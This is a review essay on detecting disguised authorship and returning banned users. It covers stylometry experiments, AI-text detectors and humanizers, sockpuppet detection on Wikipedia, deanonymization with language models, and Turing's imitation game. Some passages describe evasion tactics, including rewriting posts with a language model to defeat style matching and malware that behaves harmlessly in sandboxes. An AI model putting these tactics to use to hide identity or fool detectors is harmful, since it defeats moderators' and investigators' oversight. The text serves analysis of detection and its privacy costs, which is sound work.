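Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits of writing. It can be very accurate when people write naturally, but earlier studies found that it did little better than guessing when people disguised their style. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, asked whether a classifier could still recognise that a style was disguised. They expected that it could, because hiding takes mental effort, which tends to change how people behave.

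Their 68 writers each supplied about 5,000 words of their existing business or academic writing, then wrote two new 500-word pieces. In one, they described their neighbourhood while hiding their own style (obfuscation). In the other, they described a day in the third person while copying the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* (imitation). Twelve of the writers came from an earlier study and the other 56 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

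The classifier used 707 features, including the frequencies of letters, punctuation marks, parts of speech and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "there"). It labelled each text as regular, obfuscated or imitated. The researchers split the texts at random into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

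The overall F-measure (F1) was 96.6 per cent, and the F-measure for telling imitation from obfuscation was about 87 per cent. The overall figure overstates how well the classifier detects disguise, because it weights each class by its size and, judging from the scores, about nine in ten texts were regular. A much cruder set of nine features scored 89 per cent overall, despite scoring only 48 per cent on imitation and 43 per cent on obfuscation. The rates for each class are more informative. With all 707 features, the classifier correctly labelled 83 per cent of the imitations and 86 per cent of the obfuscated texts, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the regular ones.

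That is still a strong result, but some of it may be due to subject matter. Every obfuscated text described a neighbourhood and every imitation described someone's day, while the regular texts were essays and reports. The most useful features for recognising imitation included "she", "he", "her", "beneath" and "beside". In the obfuscated texts, people used "there", "are" and "my" more than usual. Anyone telling a story or describing a street might use these words, whether or not they were disguising their style.

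Afroz and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the classifier did about as well without the features that reflect content, and that function words indicate personal style whatever the topic. But they also attribute the pronouns in the imitations to the instruction to write in the third person, so function words did depend on the task. A better control would have been for the same people to also describe their neighbourhoods in their natural style.

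Other features look more like the result of a shared idea of how to hide. Obfuscated texts had shorter sentences and simpler words, and "alot", "cuz" and "thats" were among the signs of obfuscation. Many people apparently tried to sound less educated. But these differences could also come partly from comparing office reports with casual pieces written for five dollars.

Juola (2012), in *Detecting Stylistic Deception*, got a similar result using only the 12 writers from the earlier study. His program compared three-character sequences and gave each test text the label of the most similar training text. He trained it on texts by nine of the writers and passages by McCarthy, then tested it on the other three writers, so it could not rely on their individual habits. It correctly labelled 5 of 6 disguised texts and 22 of 28 honest ones, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

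The six texts most similar to one writer's imitation of McCarthy were all other people's disguised writing, and none was by McCarthy. Juola suggests that people have a fairly uniform sense of what it means to write as someone else. However, the writers all had the same two assignments, and the three-character sequences used to compare them also pick up topic, so the similarity may partly reflect shared topics.

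### Contest winners and a long-running hoax

Afroz and colleagues also tested their classifier on disguises unlike those in its training data. They collected 33 winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner, and 32 excerpts from the novelists' own books. A classifier trained on part of this collection recognised 94 per cent of the imitations in the rest, with an F-measure of 88.6 per cent, but also flagged 19 per cent of the genuine excerpts. The original classifier, trained on the 68 writers, recognised only 57.1 per cent of the contest imitations. The researchers give no false positive rate for that test, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing it did.

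The contest entries differed from the Mechanical Turk imitations in several ways. The contestants imitated Hemingway or Faulkner instead of McCarthy, and they chose their own topics. Most of the winners were professional writers, and their prizes included a trip to Florence. The contestants were also better at imitation. A program that assigned each imitation to McCarthy, Hemingway or Faulkner chose the intended author for 84 per cent of the Hemingway entries and 67 per cent of the Faulkner entries, but for only 47 per cent of the McCarthy imitations from Mechanical Turk.

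The other test concerned a hoax by Thomas MacMaster, an American man who began posting in an online discussion group in 2006 as Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American woman. He later started a blog in her name, "A Gay Girl in Damascus", which several news organisations believed was genuine. When a supposed cousin announced that Amina had been abducted, the resulting attention exposed the hoax.

The classifier trained on the 68 writers flagged 14 per cent of the blog posts and none of Amina's posts in the discussion group. Afroz and colleagues put the flags down to error. Ordinary authorship recognition did better on the blog. Given a choice of MacMaster, his wife and the Amina of the discussion group, it attributed 54 per cent of the posts to MacMaster. But this is fairly weak evidence of who wrote them, because there were so few candidates and no comparison with blogs by unrelated people.

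Afroz and colleagues conclude that a false style is hard to keep up for long. Amina's posts in the discussion group are a counterexample, because authorship recognition attributed none of them to MacMaster. Afroz and colleagues also point out that someone running a long hoax has time to write carefully and edit. A banned user who spends months building a new identity on a forum may be more like MacMaster than like someone who spends half an hour on a paid task. If so, looking for signs of hiding may be less useful than comparing the new account with old ones, which the next section covers.

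### Disguises made by software

People can also have a program disguise their writing. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested whether such disguise can be detected, using three programs that change words or sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. They expected altered texts to read less smoothly than human writing. To measure smoothness, they used language models to estimate how probable each word was in its context, and trained classifiers on the pattern of probabilities. On average, the original texts contained more high-probability words.

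They tried 160 combinations of language model, features and classifier on academic essays and blog posts, training on five authors and testing on five others. For each kind of text, they tested all the disguised documents and then only those that had fooled an authorship classifier. The table gives F1 for the best combination in each case, and for a classifier with features like those of Afroz and colleagues.

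| Disguised texts in the test | Best smoothness classifier | Features made for human disguises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays, all | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Essays that fooled the authorship classifier | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Blog posts, all | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Blog posts that fooled the authorship classifier | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The best combinations average 0.87. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of 160 by their test scores, and half of the combinations averaged 0.72 or less. Even so, most of these disguises were clearly detectable. The ones that fooled the authorship classifier were generally easier to detect, perhaps because the software had changed them more.

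These results support the weaker claim, that particular tactics leave traces. The same three programs produced the disguises in the training and test data, so the experiment did not test disguises from unfamiliar programs. Features that worked well on human disguises worked much less well on the programs' disguises, even after retraining. The average error rate on the essays also varied by program, from 7 to 72 per cent.

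Mahmood and colleagues recommend that future programs for hiding an author's style preserve the smoothness of the text. Large language models write very smoothly, and *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers already see them as a natural way to do this. If a model rewrites a person's post, a detector would have to recognise human ideas in a machine's wording.

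Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested five detectors of AI-written text. They started with 1,800 human texts and used four fairly small language models to produce three more versions of each: a new text by the model, the model's rewrite of that new text, and its rewrite of the human text. With thresholds set for a 1 per cent false positive rate, the two best detectors caught 91 and 94 per cent of the new texts, 78 and 83 per cent of the models' rewrites of their own texts, and only 31 and 15 per cent of their rewrites of human texts. A person who uses a model to hide their style would produce the last kind of text. These detectors were not built to find rewriting, though, and a classifier trained on rewritten human texts might do better.

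Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, report a more encouraging result for detection. They had language models rewrite 92 passages of US government prose in a deliberately artificial style, then had another model, called a humanizer, rewrite the results to look human. They used Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, to estimate whether a human or an AI had produced each text. Jev separated the humanized texts from the human originals with an AUC of 0.86, while four specialised detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.69.

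The researchers gave Jev no examples from the humanizer, so this test comes closer to detecting an unfamiliar tactic than the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues. The false positives would be a serious problem in practice. When the researchers flagged every text that Jev scored as more likely AI than human, they flagged 24 per cent of the untouched originals. A stricter threshold flagged 5 per cent of the originals and caught 57 per cent of the humanized texts.

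Extra disguise can make text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that this happened when a small language model lightly paraphrased text by ChatGPT, because the small model added patterns of its own.

However, all these detectors look for signs that a machine chose the words, so someone who asks a language model to polish their English may leave the same trace as someone who asks it to hide who they are.

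### Lying and hiding an identity

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) seems to contradict Afroz and colleagues. It reviews the research on deceptive writing and finds no evidence that deception leaves a consistent stylistic trace across different kinds of content.

Most of the studies behind this conclusion are about lies, fraud and fake reviews, and their findings on the signs of deception conflict. In five of them, deceptive writers used "I" and other first-person pronouns more, while in four they used them less. In a study of company conference calls, deceptive finance chiefs used more words of certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more words of hesitation. Fake hotel reviews had more positive words than genuine ones when they praised the hotel and more negative words when they criticised it. That suggests the emotional words reflect what the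 writer wants readers to believe rather than the stress of lying.

Signs like these can still be useful within one kind of text. For example, one classifier recognised fake positive hotel reviews with about 90 per cent accuracy. But Gröndahl and Asokan argue that a classifier trained on hotel reviews would probably fail on e-mails or scientific papers. They recommend comparing the content of different texts instead, since spammers and trolls often repeat themselves.

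Lying and hiding an identity are different things, and a person can do either without the other. A whistleblower, for example, may tell the truth under a false name. Gröndahl and Asokan's main finding is about false or misleading messages, while Afroz and colleagues' is about disguised authorship, so both can be right.

Afroz and colleagues also tried 20 features from research on lying, which gave an F-measure of 75 per cent on imitation and 60 per cent on obfuscation. They take this as a sign that similar changes in language accompany any kind of hiding. The review by Gröndahl and Asokan counts against this broader claim, and so do some of Afroz and colleagues' own results. When they used only the 12 writers from the earlier study, the lying features identified just one of the 12 obfuscated texts.

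Gröndahl and Asokan also consider disguised authorship. They doubt that obfuscation in general leaves a trace, because detecting it requires knowing the method. This prediction rests on little evidence. Only two of the studies in their review of obfuscation had tested whether a classifier could recognise the disguise, and both succeeded on the methods they tried. In one, a classifier identified with 91 per cent accuracy whether Google or Bing had translated a text. Gröndahl and Asokan did not count the detection experiment by Afroz and colleagues.

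The experiments on contest entries, the hoax, and obfuscation software mostly fit the prediction, because detection got much worse whenever the disguise differed from those the features or classifier were designed for. They don't rule out a common trace that researchers haven't yet measured. But a forum that trained a classifier on disguises it had already caught would have little reason to expect the classifier to detect other kinds.

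### Changing what the evader can see

In fields other than writing, a defender can sometimes look for a reaction to being observed, without knowing what a disguise looks like. Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it is. An analyst can therefore run the same program in a sandbox and on a machine that looks like an ordinary user's, and compare what it does.

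Suppose the program contacts an unknown server in nine of ten runs on the ordinary machine and in none of ten in the sandbox. If the environment made no difference, the chance of all nine contacts occurring on the ordinary machine would be about 1 in 17,000. The analyst doesn't need to know how the program recognised the sandbox, so the comparison can expose a trick nobody has seen before.

Comparing a program's behaviour in two environments reveals hiding only if the program treats them differently. The comparison misses malware that recognises both as tests and behaves harmlessly in each. It also misses malware that recognises neither, but that malware will behave badly in both, so an ordinary detector may catch it. Harmless software can also behave differently in the two environments, for example because its copy protection stops it from running on a simulated computer.

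Avoiding a known reporting threshold can leave a trace in cash deposits. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some people keep their deposits below that amount to avoid a report, although doing so is a crime. If enough people do this, an unusual number of deposits will fall just under the threshold.

Suppose an analyst fits a smooth curve to the numbers of deposits at other amounts, and it predicts 400 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. The bank recorded 520. The standard deviation from chance would be about 20, so the excess of 120 is six standard deviations and almost certainly not due to chance. But the analyst cannot tell which deposits make up the excess. A deposit picked at random from that range has a 23 per cent chance of being one of them (120 out of 520). There are also innocent reasons to stay just below $10,000. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers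 no more than $10,000 in cash might go to the bank whenever the till gets close to that amount.

Both methods rely on the fact that adversarial drift, unlike other kinds, depends on the detector. A forum could try something similar by changing a rule and seeing which accounts change their behaviour soon afterwards. This would miss evaders who had settled into a new identity and no longer reacted to the rules, and it would flag innocent members who obeyed the new rule.

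### Detecting a disguise and seeing through it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Since it was hard to build classifiers that labelled such inputs correctly, many image recognition researchers had tried to build detectors that would reject them. They assumed that it is easier to notice a disguise than to work out what is behind it.

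Take a detector that labels an original input correctly. Suppose that for every alteration of that input up to a distance ε, the detector either rejects the altered version or still labels it correctly. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that gives the correct label, without rejecting anything, for every alteration up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
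2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and use the label the detector gives that.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original is one and lies within ε/2 of the altered input. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, which is within ε/2 of the original, so it is within ε of the original. The detector either rejects an input in that range or labels it correctly. Since it accepted this one, the label is correct.

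For example, suppose inputs are points on a line and ε is 4. If the original is at 10 and the altered input is at 12, the search covers the points from 10 to 14. All of these are within 4 of the original, so any label the detector gives them is correct.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands alterations up to ε. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time. The search in step 2 could take impractically long, so the construction isn't useful for building classifiers. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does.

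He therefore uses the proof to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far better than any then known. One was reported to be 75 per cent accurate against alterations of up to 2.9 units. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45 units, where the best known classifier had 30 per cent. The likely explanation is that most of the researchers tested their detectors against fixed attacks rather than attackers who adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors.

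The same argument can apply to writing if the distance between texts obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. One such distance is the number of words that differ between two texts of the same length. Suppose a system correctly identifies who wrote each unaltered text, and for any version with up to 100 words replaced, it either identifies the right author or flags the text as disguised. With unlimited computing time, one could then use the system to identify the author of any text with up to 50 words replaced.

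Tramèr's result is about detectors that withstand every possible alteration within a limit. It need not conflict with the finding that people can hide who they are but not the fact that they are hiding, because Afroz and colleagues and Juola tested classifiers against people who did not know what the classifiers looked for. The gap between detecting a disguise and seeing through it may therefore shrink when evaders study the detector. The proof is no help with someone who rewrites a whole text, since the limit would have to be large enough to include other people's ordinary writing.

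### People with innocent reasons to hide

Even a perfect detector of hiding would flag people who have done nothing wrong. Juola mentions whistleblowers and activists who would face retaliation if identified. Others may want to keep a health problem or a hobby separate from their working life.

Suppose that 10,000 people join the forum in a year, including 100 banned users, all of whom hide their style, and 300 innocent people who also hide theirs. A classifier that recognised hiding perfectly would flag 400 people, only one in four of whom would be a banned user. Improving the classifier could not raise that share, because it depends only on how many people of each kind are hiding. At the rates from Juola's small experiment, a true positive rate of 83 per cent and a false positive rate of 21 per cent, the forum would flag about 2,390 people, and only about one in 29 would be a banned user.

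Innocent people who disguise their writing style can put themselves at greater risk. Juola warns that an observer who thinks the innocent have nothing to hide may treat the disguise as suspicious. If someone uses a specialised program to do this, the traces it leaves could also narrow the list of possible authors to the few people who have it.

Juola also suggests that the absence of a trace could be evidence that a text is genuine, for example when a defendant claims that someone else imitated their style. In his experiment, 79 per cent of the honest texts and 17 per cent of the disguised ones were classified as honest. That classification would therefore reduce the odds of a disguise by a factor of about five, though the estimate rests on only six disguised texts. The classifier of Afroz and colleagues failed to flag 86 per cent of the hoax blog posts and, in their main experiment, correctly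 passed 98.5 per cent of regular texts. If those rates applied, passing the classifier would reduce the odds of a disguise by only about 13 per cent.

A disguise is also less suspicious when more people use one. Juola compares stylistic disguise with encrypted e-mail, which can attract attention because it is rare. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, hoped that everyone would routinely encrypt their e-mail so that nobody would look suspicious for doing it. If people routinely have language models rewrite their posts, signs of rewriting will become a poor clue that someone is hiding.

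## Recognising the same person after a change of identity

A forum can find a banned user who has returned by comparing new accounts with banned ones and looking for features the user hasn't changed, either through carelessness or because changing them would take too much effort. This can work even if the disguise itself leaves no trace, but only for people whose earlier behaviour is on record.

### Cues ranked by the cost of changing them

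A cue is a property that two accounts can share, such as a name or a favourite topic. Game models of evasion favour features that evaders lose a lot by changing, so it makes sense to rank cues by the size of that loss.

| Cue | What changing it costs the evader | Why a match can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, e-mail address, stated age | Almost nothing | Anyone can choose a similar name |
| Network address | A little effort | Households and offices share addresses |
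| Device or payment card | Money, or the trouble of borrowing one | Family members share devices |
| Social ties | Contact with friends and followers | Friends know many of the same people |
| Habits of writing and timing | Constant attention | People from one region or profession have similar habits |
| Goal | The reason for coming back | Other people want the same thing |

*From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) is an interview study of how children get round age checks. One 13-year-old whom TikTok had banned opened another account and gave her age as 16. Children also described opening new accounts on the same device, so the device would have been a better cue than the name or the age. Network addresses are less useful. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) measured traffic from bots that try to avoid detection and found that lists of suspicious addresses covered only about 16 per cent.

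Payment fraud involves several of these cues at once. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) follows one payment history in which, after a rejection, the next attempt used a new card but came from the same device and network address. It also describes a cluster of 374 histories, most of them evasive, in which 95.6 per cent of the next attempts after a rejection were at the same merchant, compared with 70.7 per cent outside the cluster. The median wait was 4.8 minutes in the cluster and 22.8 hours outside it. These people presumably changed the card because the system had rejected it, and kept the merchant because they wanted something there. An honest customer whose card fails may do the same, and some of the legitimate histories in the study did look like evasion.

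The order in the table isn't the same for everyone. A new phone is expensive for a teenager but not for a company, which might find it harder to change its employees' working hours.

### Ban evaders on Wikipedia

Wikipedia doesn't label ban evasion, so Niverthi and colleagues derived their pairs of accounts from its records of sockpuppets. In March 2021 these listed 19,395 groups of accounts, which the researchers reduced to 18,707 by merging groups that overlapped. Within each group, they paired a banned account (the parent) with the first account opened after its ban (the child), provided no other account in the group was banned in between. This gave 32,661 pairs. They kept only the first pair from each group, 8,551 in all, so that people who returned many times would not dominate the data.

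The median evader came back after just under five days. The new account lasted three and a half days and made six edits, much less than the old one. A detector therefore has little time and text to work with.

The pages people edited were a much better cue than their language. Average page overlap was more than a thousand times higher for two accounts of the same person than for unrelated accounts. The words in edit comments overlapped eight times as much (0.08 against 0.01), and the words added to articles two and a half times as much (0.118 against 0.046). Scores for psychological categories of words, such as those expressing emotion, differed almost as much between accounts of the same person as between unrelated accounts (0.035 against 0.039).

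Evaders whose second account outlived the first changed their usernames, the easiest cue to change, more than other evaders did. Niverthi and colleagues measured the distance between old and new usernames on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. It averaged 0.91 for these evaders, the same as for unrelated accounts, and 0.84 for the rest. But their old and new accounts overlapped more in the pages they edited (0.136 against 0.115), the hardest cue to change. Part of that difference may come from how long the accounts lasted, since accounts that make more edits have more opportunity to overlap.

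The AUC rose from 0.78 at an evader's first ban to 0.90 once the new account was under suspicion, but the comparison group also changed. At the first stage, a person's editing history alone gave an AUC of 0.724, while dates and durations did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about timing habits in general, because the features included the day an account opened but not the hours its owner was active. At the last stage, the system also ranked about 50 possible parents for each child account and placed the true parent in the top five in 99.2 per cent of cases.

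An innocent newcomer is more likely to be falsely matched on a site with many banned accounts. If the site compares the newcomer with 1,000 banned accounts, and each comparison independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a false match, the newcomer has a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one.

Later work on Wikipedia has tried to learn the habits of particular people. Raszewski and De Kock trained a separate classifier for each investigation, using page titles and the comments that editors leave on their edits. Each classifier started from a shared model, which they had trained on 12,194 other investigations to adapt quickly to a new person. The average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 without this preparation. A model trained on all the other investigations pooled together reached only 0.63, even after further training on the particular person. This suggests that the habits sockpuppets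 share are less useful than those peculiar to one person, although Raszewski and De Kock say the result may have other causes.

Raszewski and De Kock's best classifier found 71 per cent of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69 per cent of the edits it flagged came from sockpuppets. About a third of all edits in the data came from sockpuppets, so a flag multiplied the odds that an edit was a sockpuppet's by only about four. Nearly a quarter of the edits had no comment. The researchers conclude that the classifier can't replace human investigators, but could give them additional evidence or suggest accounts to examine.

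The newest data set, used in the bot-detection study *FISSION* (2026), is much larger, with 3.3 million Wikipedia accounts, of which 4 per cent are known sockpuppets. The study's main experiments include only accounts with at least ten edits, and 41 per cent of those are sockpuppets. The data no longer show which accounts had the same operator, which is needed to test recognition. One person's accounts may therefore be in both the training and the test data, and a good score could come partly from recognising people from the training data.

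### Why careless evaders are over-represented

Researchers can label two accounts as the same person's only if somebody has linked them, and moderators link accounts by looking for similarities. The confirmed pairs therefore overrepresent people who left obvious similarities.

Suppose 100 banned users return to a forum. Fifty go back to their old pages and 50 avoid them. Moderators catch 40 of the first group and five of the second. Of the 45 confirmed evaders, 40 (89 per cent) went back to their old pages, compared with half of all evaders.

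A classifier fitted to the confirmed cases will rely too much on page overlap and too readily clear people who show none. If innocent newcomers almost never edit the same pages, a lack of overlap should halve the odds that a newcomer is a returned user. In the confirmed cases, only one evader in nine lacked this cue, so the classifier divides the odds by nine. Testing it on other confirmed pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they have the same bias. To detect the mistake, the forum would have to investigate some accounts at random, or find evaders by a method that doesn't use these cues.

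### Matching authors with language models

Older methods for matching people across websites needed structured data such as film ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used large language models to match people from ordinary posts. One model summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as their interests, work and style. Software then searches for the candidates with the most similar summaries. Another model compares the best candidates and picks one or none, and the system reports a match only if its confidence is high enough.

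In the largest test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from about 89,000 candidates. The system's recall, the share of people it matched correctly, was 54 per cent at 90 per cent precision and 45 per cent at 99 per cent precision. At 99 per cent precision, the search without the final comparison matched only 4.4 per cent, and a method based on the older work matched 0.1 per cent. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced recall at 90 per cent precision only from 68 to 55 per cent.

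How much a person had revealed mattered more. In a second test, the researchers matched 9,781 Reddit users across film forums using only what they had written about films. Recall at 90 per cent precision was 8.5 per cent overall, but ranged from 3 per cent for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48 per cent for those who had mentioned at least ten. In a third test, which was closer to ban evasion, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts, a year apart, and looked for the later part among 10,000 candidates. They matched a third of the users at 99 per cent precision.

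None of these people were trying to hide the link. The Hacker News users had posted their LinkedIn addresses in their own profiles, and the researchers removed these and other direct identifiers before the test. Each Reddit user had written both parts under one name. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who care about anonymity. They argue that false matches should be no more common, because a well-calibrated system would not guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

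That argument matters most when few of the people under investigation have a match. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of people who have a true match among the candidates. Of these people, TPR (recall) is the share whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to someone else. FPIR is the share of people without a true match whom the system matches to someone.

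According to the paper, recall is still about 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. That requires the system to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, so the estimate must rest on having seen no false matches among them. The true rate of false matches could still plausibly be as high as 0.06 per cent, which would reduce precision to about 1.5 per cent. The experiment is therefore too small to show how well the method works when matches are this rare.

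Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, came closer to testing people who hide their identity. They tested whether an AI company could recognise its earlier customers from their questions alone when a service passed on the questions without revealing who asked them. At a threshold where 10 per cent of strangers had at least one conversation wrongly matched to a known customer, the method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, but for at most 10 per cent of 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. Using software to rewrite the questions and hide personal details and style made almost no difference.

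The programmers may have been easier to recognise because they kept returning to the same projects, even though the researchers had removed file paths and project names. If so, they could still be recognised by their goals after the software had changed their style. But the software treated everyone the same way, and a person who knew about the matching could also have changed what they worked on.

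Recognising someone by style alone takes more text than most returning users provide. Six short Wikipedia edits, for example, are unlikely to be enough. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), the usual requirements are several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and several hundred words of the disputed text. Each text should also have a single author, and the known and disputed writing should be of a similar kind.

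### Features that one account can't control

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system Facebook uses to detect fake accounts from their social ties. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, the system describes each account with more than 20,000 "deep features", such as the average age of the user's friends. Someone running a fake account can change its stated age in a moment, but to change the average age of its friends they have to persuade other people to accept or end friendships.

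VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019) reports the company's own estimate, given by a Facebook engineer, that the system reduced abusive accounts by 20 per cent over two years. The system separates fake accounts from real ones but does not establish who owns them, so the result is better evidence for the value of hard-to-control features than for the accuracy of linking accounts to the same person.

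Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, says it linked accounts to their operators. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

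The cues came from several levels of the table. Anthropic describes shared payment methods, synchronised activity and similarly structured prompts, all aimed at a few of Claude's abilities. It also used network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that wanted Claude's best answers could replace its accounts but couldn't easily stop requesting those answers.

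Anthropic published no error rates, and outsiders can't verify the evidence using its statement alone. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Detecting this activity is also easier than finding one banned user, because thousands of accounts working together produce patterns that a single account doesn't.

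### Combining three cues

Several moderate cues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, exactly one of which belongs to a particular banned user. Before looking at any cues, the odds that a given account is the right one are 1 to 99,999. The account shares three cues with the banned one:

- It posts in the same obscure discussions (likelihood ratio 50).
- It uses the same unusual expressions (likelihood ratio 40).
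- It is active at the same hours (likelihood ratio 30).

If the cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 60,000. The posterior odds are then 60,000 to 99,999, so the probability that the account belongs to the same person is about 37 per cent. That may justify a closer look by a moderator, but the account is still more likely to belong to someone else.

If the user has a language model rewrite every post, the second cue no longer provides evidence either way. Its ratio becomes 1, the product falls to 1,500, and the probability falls to about 1.5 per cent, so neutralising one of the three cues removes nearly all of the suspicion.

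The forum can make things worse by treating the missing cue as evidence of innocence. A ratio of 40 could mean that 80 per cent of true pairs and 2 per cent of unrelated pairs share unusual expressions. A pair without them would then have a ratio of 20 to 98, or about 0.2, and the probability would fall to 0.3 per cent. This lower probability is right only for people who don't change their style, and evaders routinely do.

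The 37 per cent figure is also too high if the cues depend on each other. Niverthi and colleagues expected accounts that edit the same pages to use similar words, whether or not they have the same owner. Two strangers on the forum who follow the same local football club may post in the same discussions, use the same expressions and be active after the same matches. Multiplying the three ratios counts their shared interest three times.

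The correct second ratio compares only pairs that already share the first cue. Suppose that, among pairs that post in the same discussions, 20 per cent of unrelated pairs and still 80 per cent of true pairs also share unusual expressions. The second ratio is then 4 instead of 40. Even if the third ratio is unchanged, the product falls to 6,000 and the probability to 5.7 per cent. Dependence between the cues among true pairs can raise the second ratio, but only slightly here, because the share of true pairs can't exceed 100 per cent.

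### When a match points to the wrong person

A match between accounts doesn't always mean the same person runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme that probably had two types of operator, a core group and contractors. In another case, OpenAI attributed accounts to what was probably a company's social media team. If one member of such a team replaces another, the writing style and working hours may change while the goal stays the same. A forum's moderators could then miss the connection, or blame the new employee for what the previous one wrote.

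People who use the same tools can also look alike. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found that many ready-made packages for building fraudulent websites contained very similar or identical code for avoiding detection. Two sites with the same code may therefore be run by unrelated people who used the same supplier. Anthropic found a related problem when one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the alleged distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

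Somebody may also create a match on purpose. A member who wants a rival banned could open an abusive account that posts in the rival's favourite discussions and copies their expressions. Such imitation can work, since *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites earlier research in which copying another person's style sharply reduced the accuracy of authorship recognition.

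A cue that a returning user can't easily drop may still be easy for someone else to copy. A banned user who returns to continue a quarrel can't avoid the topic, but anyone else can take it up. Suppose a moderator thinks a suspect is ten times as likely to be running an abusive account as to be framed by someone else. If an impostor would reproduce the cues just as well, further matches can't change those odds, and the chance that the suspect is innocent stays at one in eleven. The moderator needs a cue that an outsider can't see or copy, such as a device record.

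### The privacy cost

A forum has to profile every newcomer to look for the few who are returning after a ban. In the earlier example of 10,000 newcomers, it would profile 9,900 innocent people to look for 100 banned ones. Raszewski and De Kock note that some Wikipedia editors keep separate accounts for their own safety when working on politically contentious articles. Their classifier has no safeguard against exposing these editors.

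Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use these methods to identify dissidents and journalists, and they withheld their code and data for fear of misuse. Niverthi and colleagues want moderators to use detection tools only in egregious cases and never to punish anyone on suspicion of evasion alone.

A site could instead limit how many accounts each person can have. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes credentials that let people prove they are real without saying who they are. For example, a site could allow each holder three verified accounts without being able to link them. A banned user could still come back twice, but the site could stop a fourth account without studying anyone's writing or friendships.

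## Turing-style tests and the definition of undetectable

An evader is undetectable if no judge could detect them from the available evidence. A single detector's failure doesn't establish this, because a better detector might have succeeded with the same evidence. Turing-style tests measure how often an impostor fools actual judges. Working out the limit on what any judge could achieve requires probability theory.

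### A man posing as a woman

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in a separate room, knowing them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man and woman type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she should probably tell the truth, but that insisting she is the woman wouldn't help, because the man can say the same.

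This first version tests deliberate concealment and involves no machine. The man is like a banned user posing as a newcomer, and the woman is like an innocent newcomer under suspicion. Her answers are not evidence in her favour if he could give the same ones just as easily.

Turing then had a machine take the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. If men fool the interrogator in 30 per cent of games, a machine that does the same meets this standard, even though the interrogator usually identifies it. Many later researchers have used a different standard, in which the machine competes with a real human and passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance. People often quote a rule about five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent success rate. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that those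 figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

### Machines as judges, and people posing as machines

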